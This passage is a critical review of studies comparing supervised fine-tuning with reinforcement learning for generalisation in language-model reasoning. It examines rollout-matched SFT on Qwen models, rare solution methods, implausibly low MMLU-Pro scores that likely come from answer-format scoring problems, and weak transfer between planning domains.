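Ren and colleagues also ran RL on the same questions with the same number of updates, and SFT scored higher on all five reasoning tests. They don't conclude that SFT is better in general, and their RL run looks weak. It reached 19.7% on AIME 2024, while Huan and colleagues reached 55.7% using RL on the same base model.

*Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tried to make the comparison between RL and SFT fairer by changing the amount of data. In its RL run, Qwen2.5-7B generated eight rollouts for each of about 17,400 mathematics problems. Ordinary SFT uses only one solution per problem, and so far fewer examples.

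The SFT datasets came from two sources, the stronger model Qwen3-14B and the copy of Qwen2.5-7B already trained with RL. The small datasets had one correct solution for each problem that the source could solve. The large ones had about 138,000 solutions, the same as the number of rollouts in the RL run. The table gives the average score on 12 tests of general reasoning outside mathematics. The base model scored 33.8 and the RL model scored 43.8.

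| Source of the SFT solutions | One solution per problem | As many solutions as RL rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| RL-trained copy | 38.7 | 43.7 |
| Best mixture of the two | 40.1 | 44.4 |

The best small mixture took 70% of its solutions from the RL-trained copy, and the best large one took 90%. Hou and colleagues conclude that SFT generalises as well as RL when the number of rollouts is the same, and better when the mixture is chosen carefully.

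The second half of that conclusion is weak. The mixture leads RL by 0.6 points, but each score has a standard error of about 0.4, so the lead is only about one standard error of the difference. The researchers also tried several mixtures and highlighted the one with the best test score. With Qwen3-8B-Base, the best mixture was half and half, which scored 42.6 against 42.5 for RL.

The first half depends on where the solutions came from. With solutions from Qwen3-14B alone, SFT stayed 7 points behind RL even after matching. It caught up only when it used solutions from a model that had already been through RL on the same problems, so this approach still requires running RL first, as in the Sokoban experiments. But the result does show that training with the SFT loss can pass on whatever general ability the RL model had gained.

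About 98,600 of the 138,000 solutions had wrong final answers, so it's surprising that they helped. According to Qwen3-32B, which graded a sample, the intermediate steps were mostly or entirely correct in 91% of them. Replacing about 10,000 wrong solutions with new correct ones made no clear difference (43.4 instead of 43.7).

Hou and colleagues also found that training on many different solutions worked better than repeating fewer solutions over several passes. This seems to contradict the benefit of repetition in the experiments by Ren and colleagues, but Hou and colleagues varied the number of solutions to each problem, whereas Ren and colleagues varied the number of problems. The solutions from the RL-trained copy were also close to what the base model could already write, so the base model may not have needed many passes to learn them.

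### Rare solution methods

To explain why more solutions help, Hou and colleagues looked at the methods the solutions used. Qwen3-32B labelled each solution, and the researchers sorted the labels into 138 methods, from factoring to generating functions. A few methods were very common and most were rare. In the data from the RL-trained copy, the number of methods that appeared at least 100 times rose from 101 with one solution per problem to 132 with eight.

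A model might learn factoring from almost any set of solutions but see parity arguments only in a large set. If a science question later requires a parity argument, only a model trained on the large set will have seen one in training.

The theoretical version of this argument uses a one-layer transformer and questions that each have $K$ valid methods. In the SFT data, method $k$ appears with probability $p_k$. At test time, only one method works. Hou and colleagues prove that, for large $K$, SFT almost always succeeds on methods with

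$$p_k \ge \frac{1}{\log K}$$

and gives the right answer at most half the time on methods with $p_k \le 1/K$. If $K$ were 100, these thresholds would be about 22% and 1%. RL succeeds on every method because its reward counts any correct answer, and in this model it learns all the methods equally well.

That equality depends on the simplified transformer starting out equally likely to use each method. A real base model is already more likely to use some methods than others. RL tends to raise the probabilities of correct answers roughly in proportion to their existing values, so a method that was rare before training may remain rare.

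More direct evidence comes from an experiment in which the researchers trained one model on solutions that used only the more common methods and another on solutions that used the full range of methods. On MMLU-Pro, the first model used rare methods 455 times and got 40 of those questions right. The second used them 550 times and got 108 right.

Most of this improvement came from a higher success rate rather than greater use of rare methods. If the second model had succeeded at the same rate as the first, its 550 attempts would have produced about 48 correct answers. The higher rate could mean that the model had learned to apply the methods better, or that the scorer recognised more of its answers.

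### Scores below chance

The second explanation deserves attention because some of the MMLU-Pro scores in this study are implausibly low. Random guessing among ten options would score about 10%. The base model scored 9.2%, and after SFT on one Qwen3-14B solution per problem it scored 1.1%. The RL model scored 45.7%.

A model guessing at random would score about 10% if the scorer could read all its answers. To score 1.1%, it would have to give a readable answer only about one time in nine. Ren and colleagues measured 34.8% for the same base model on MMLU-Pro, using a prompt that told it to put the letter of its answer in a box.

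Hou and colleagues also asked for boxed answers in their mathematics training. If they looked for answers elsewhere when scoring MMLU-Pro, a model that had learned always to use a box would lose nearly every point. The Sokoban models made a similar mistake when they kept using the old names for the moves. The request alone can't be responsible, because the RL model was trained with it too and still did well, but SFT may have made the habit harder to override. Answers long enough to hit a length limit would lose points in much the same way.

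MMLU-Pro+, a variant of the same test, shows the same pattern, with 31.8% for the RL model and 0.8% after SFT on Qwen3-14B's solutions. The next table gives recalculated averages without these two tests for the models trained on one solution per problem.

| Model | All 12 tests | Without MMLU-Pro and MMLU-Pro+ |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 33.8 | 37.5 |
| RL | 43.8 | 44.7 |
| SFT, solutions from Qwen3-14B | 34.9 | 41.7 |
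| SFT, solutions from the RL-trained copy | 38.7 | 43.2 |
| SFT, 70/30 mixture | 40.1 | 44.5 |

RL's lead over SFT with Qwen3-14B's solutions shrinks from 8.9 points to 3.0, and its lead over the mixture almost disappears. On these ten tests, SFT had caught up with RL before anyone matched the number of rollouts.

This supports the claim that SFT need not generalise worse than RL, but it weakens the evidence that SFT needs more rollouts to generalise as well. Matching the rollouts raised the average score of the model fine-tuned on the RL-trained copy's solutions by 5.0 points. Bringing its two MMLU-Pro scores up to the RL model's level would account for 3.7 of those points. The paper gives only averages for the matched runs, so readers can't check whether this happened.

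It also makes RL's transfer look smaller. Much of RL's remaining gain comes from ACPBench, where the base model scored only 23.3%, and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, where it scored only 10.9%. On the other eight tests, the base model averaged 42.6 and the RL model 44.3.

The same problem affects the other comparisons between SFT and RL. Huan and colleagues' SFT model scored 2.3% on HaluEval, a test of whether a model can recognise false statements. The questions are yes-or-no, so random answers should be right about half the time. Ren and colleagues' model scored 76.0% on the same test after one pass of similar training. In Hu and colleagues' study, the score of a model trained on finance fell from 3.3% to 1.3% on PubMedQA, which offers three possible answers. None of these low scores is good evidence about reasoning. Giving every model the same brief practice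 with each test's format, as in the experiments on task familiarity, would make the comparisons more reliable.

### Training on planning

*On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning* (2026) found little transfer between planning domains, although they might seem closer to each other than to mathematics. The paper describes a model with 1.7 billion parameters, fine-tuned on ten domains from the International Planning Competition, in which a program must find a series of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal.

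The researchers compared training on reference plans with RL that used VAL, a program that checks whether a plan works.

RL reduced the need for reference plans but didn't improve performance across domains. The researchers conclude that the model mainly learned domain-specific patterns. VAL can accept any valid plan, so a reward tied to one reference answer can't explain this failure, though it might explain the one in the Sokoban experiments.

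Model size might affect how much training on mathematics improves other kinds of reasoning. In experiments by Ren and colleagues, a smaller model gained little outside mathematics, while larger ones gained a lot. Larger models trained on mathematics alone also improved on ACPBench. Huan and colleagues reported gains of 55 to 59 points, and Hou and colleagues reported gains of 20 to 35. But ACPBench asks yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions about planning problems, which is easier than writing a complete plan. Both base models also scored below chance before the training, so some of the gains probably came from learning to give answers that the scorer could read.
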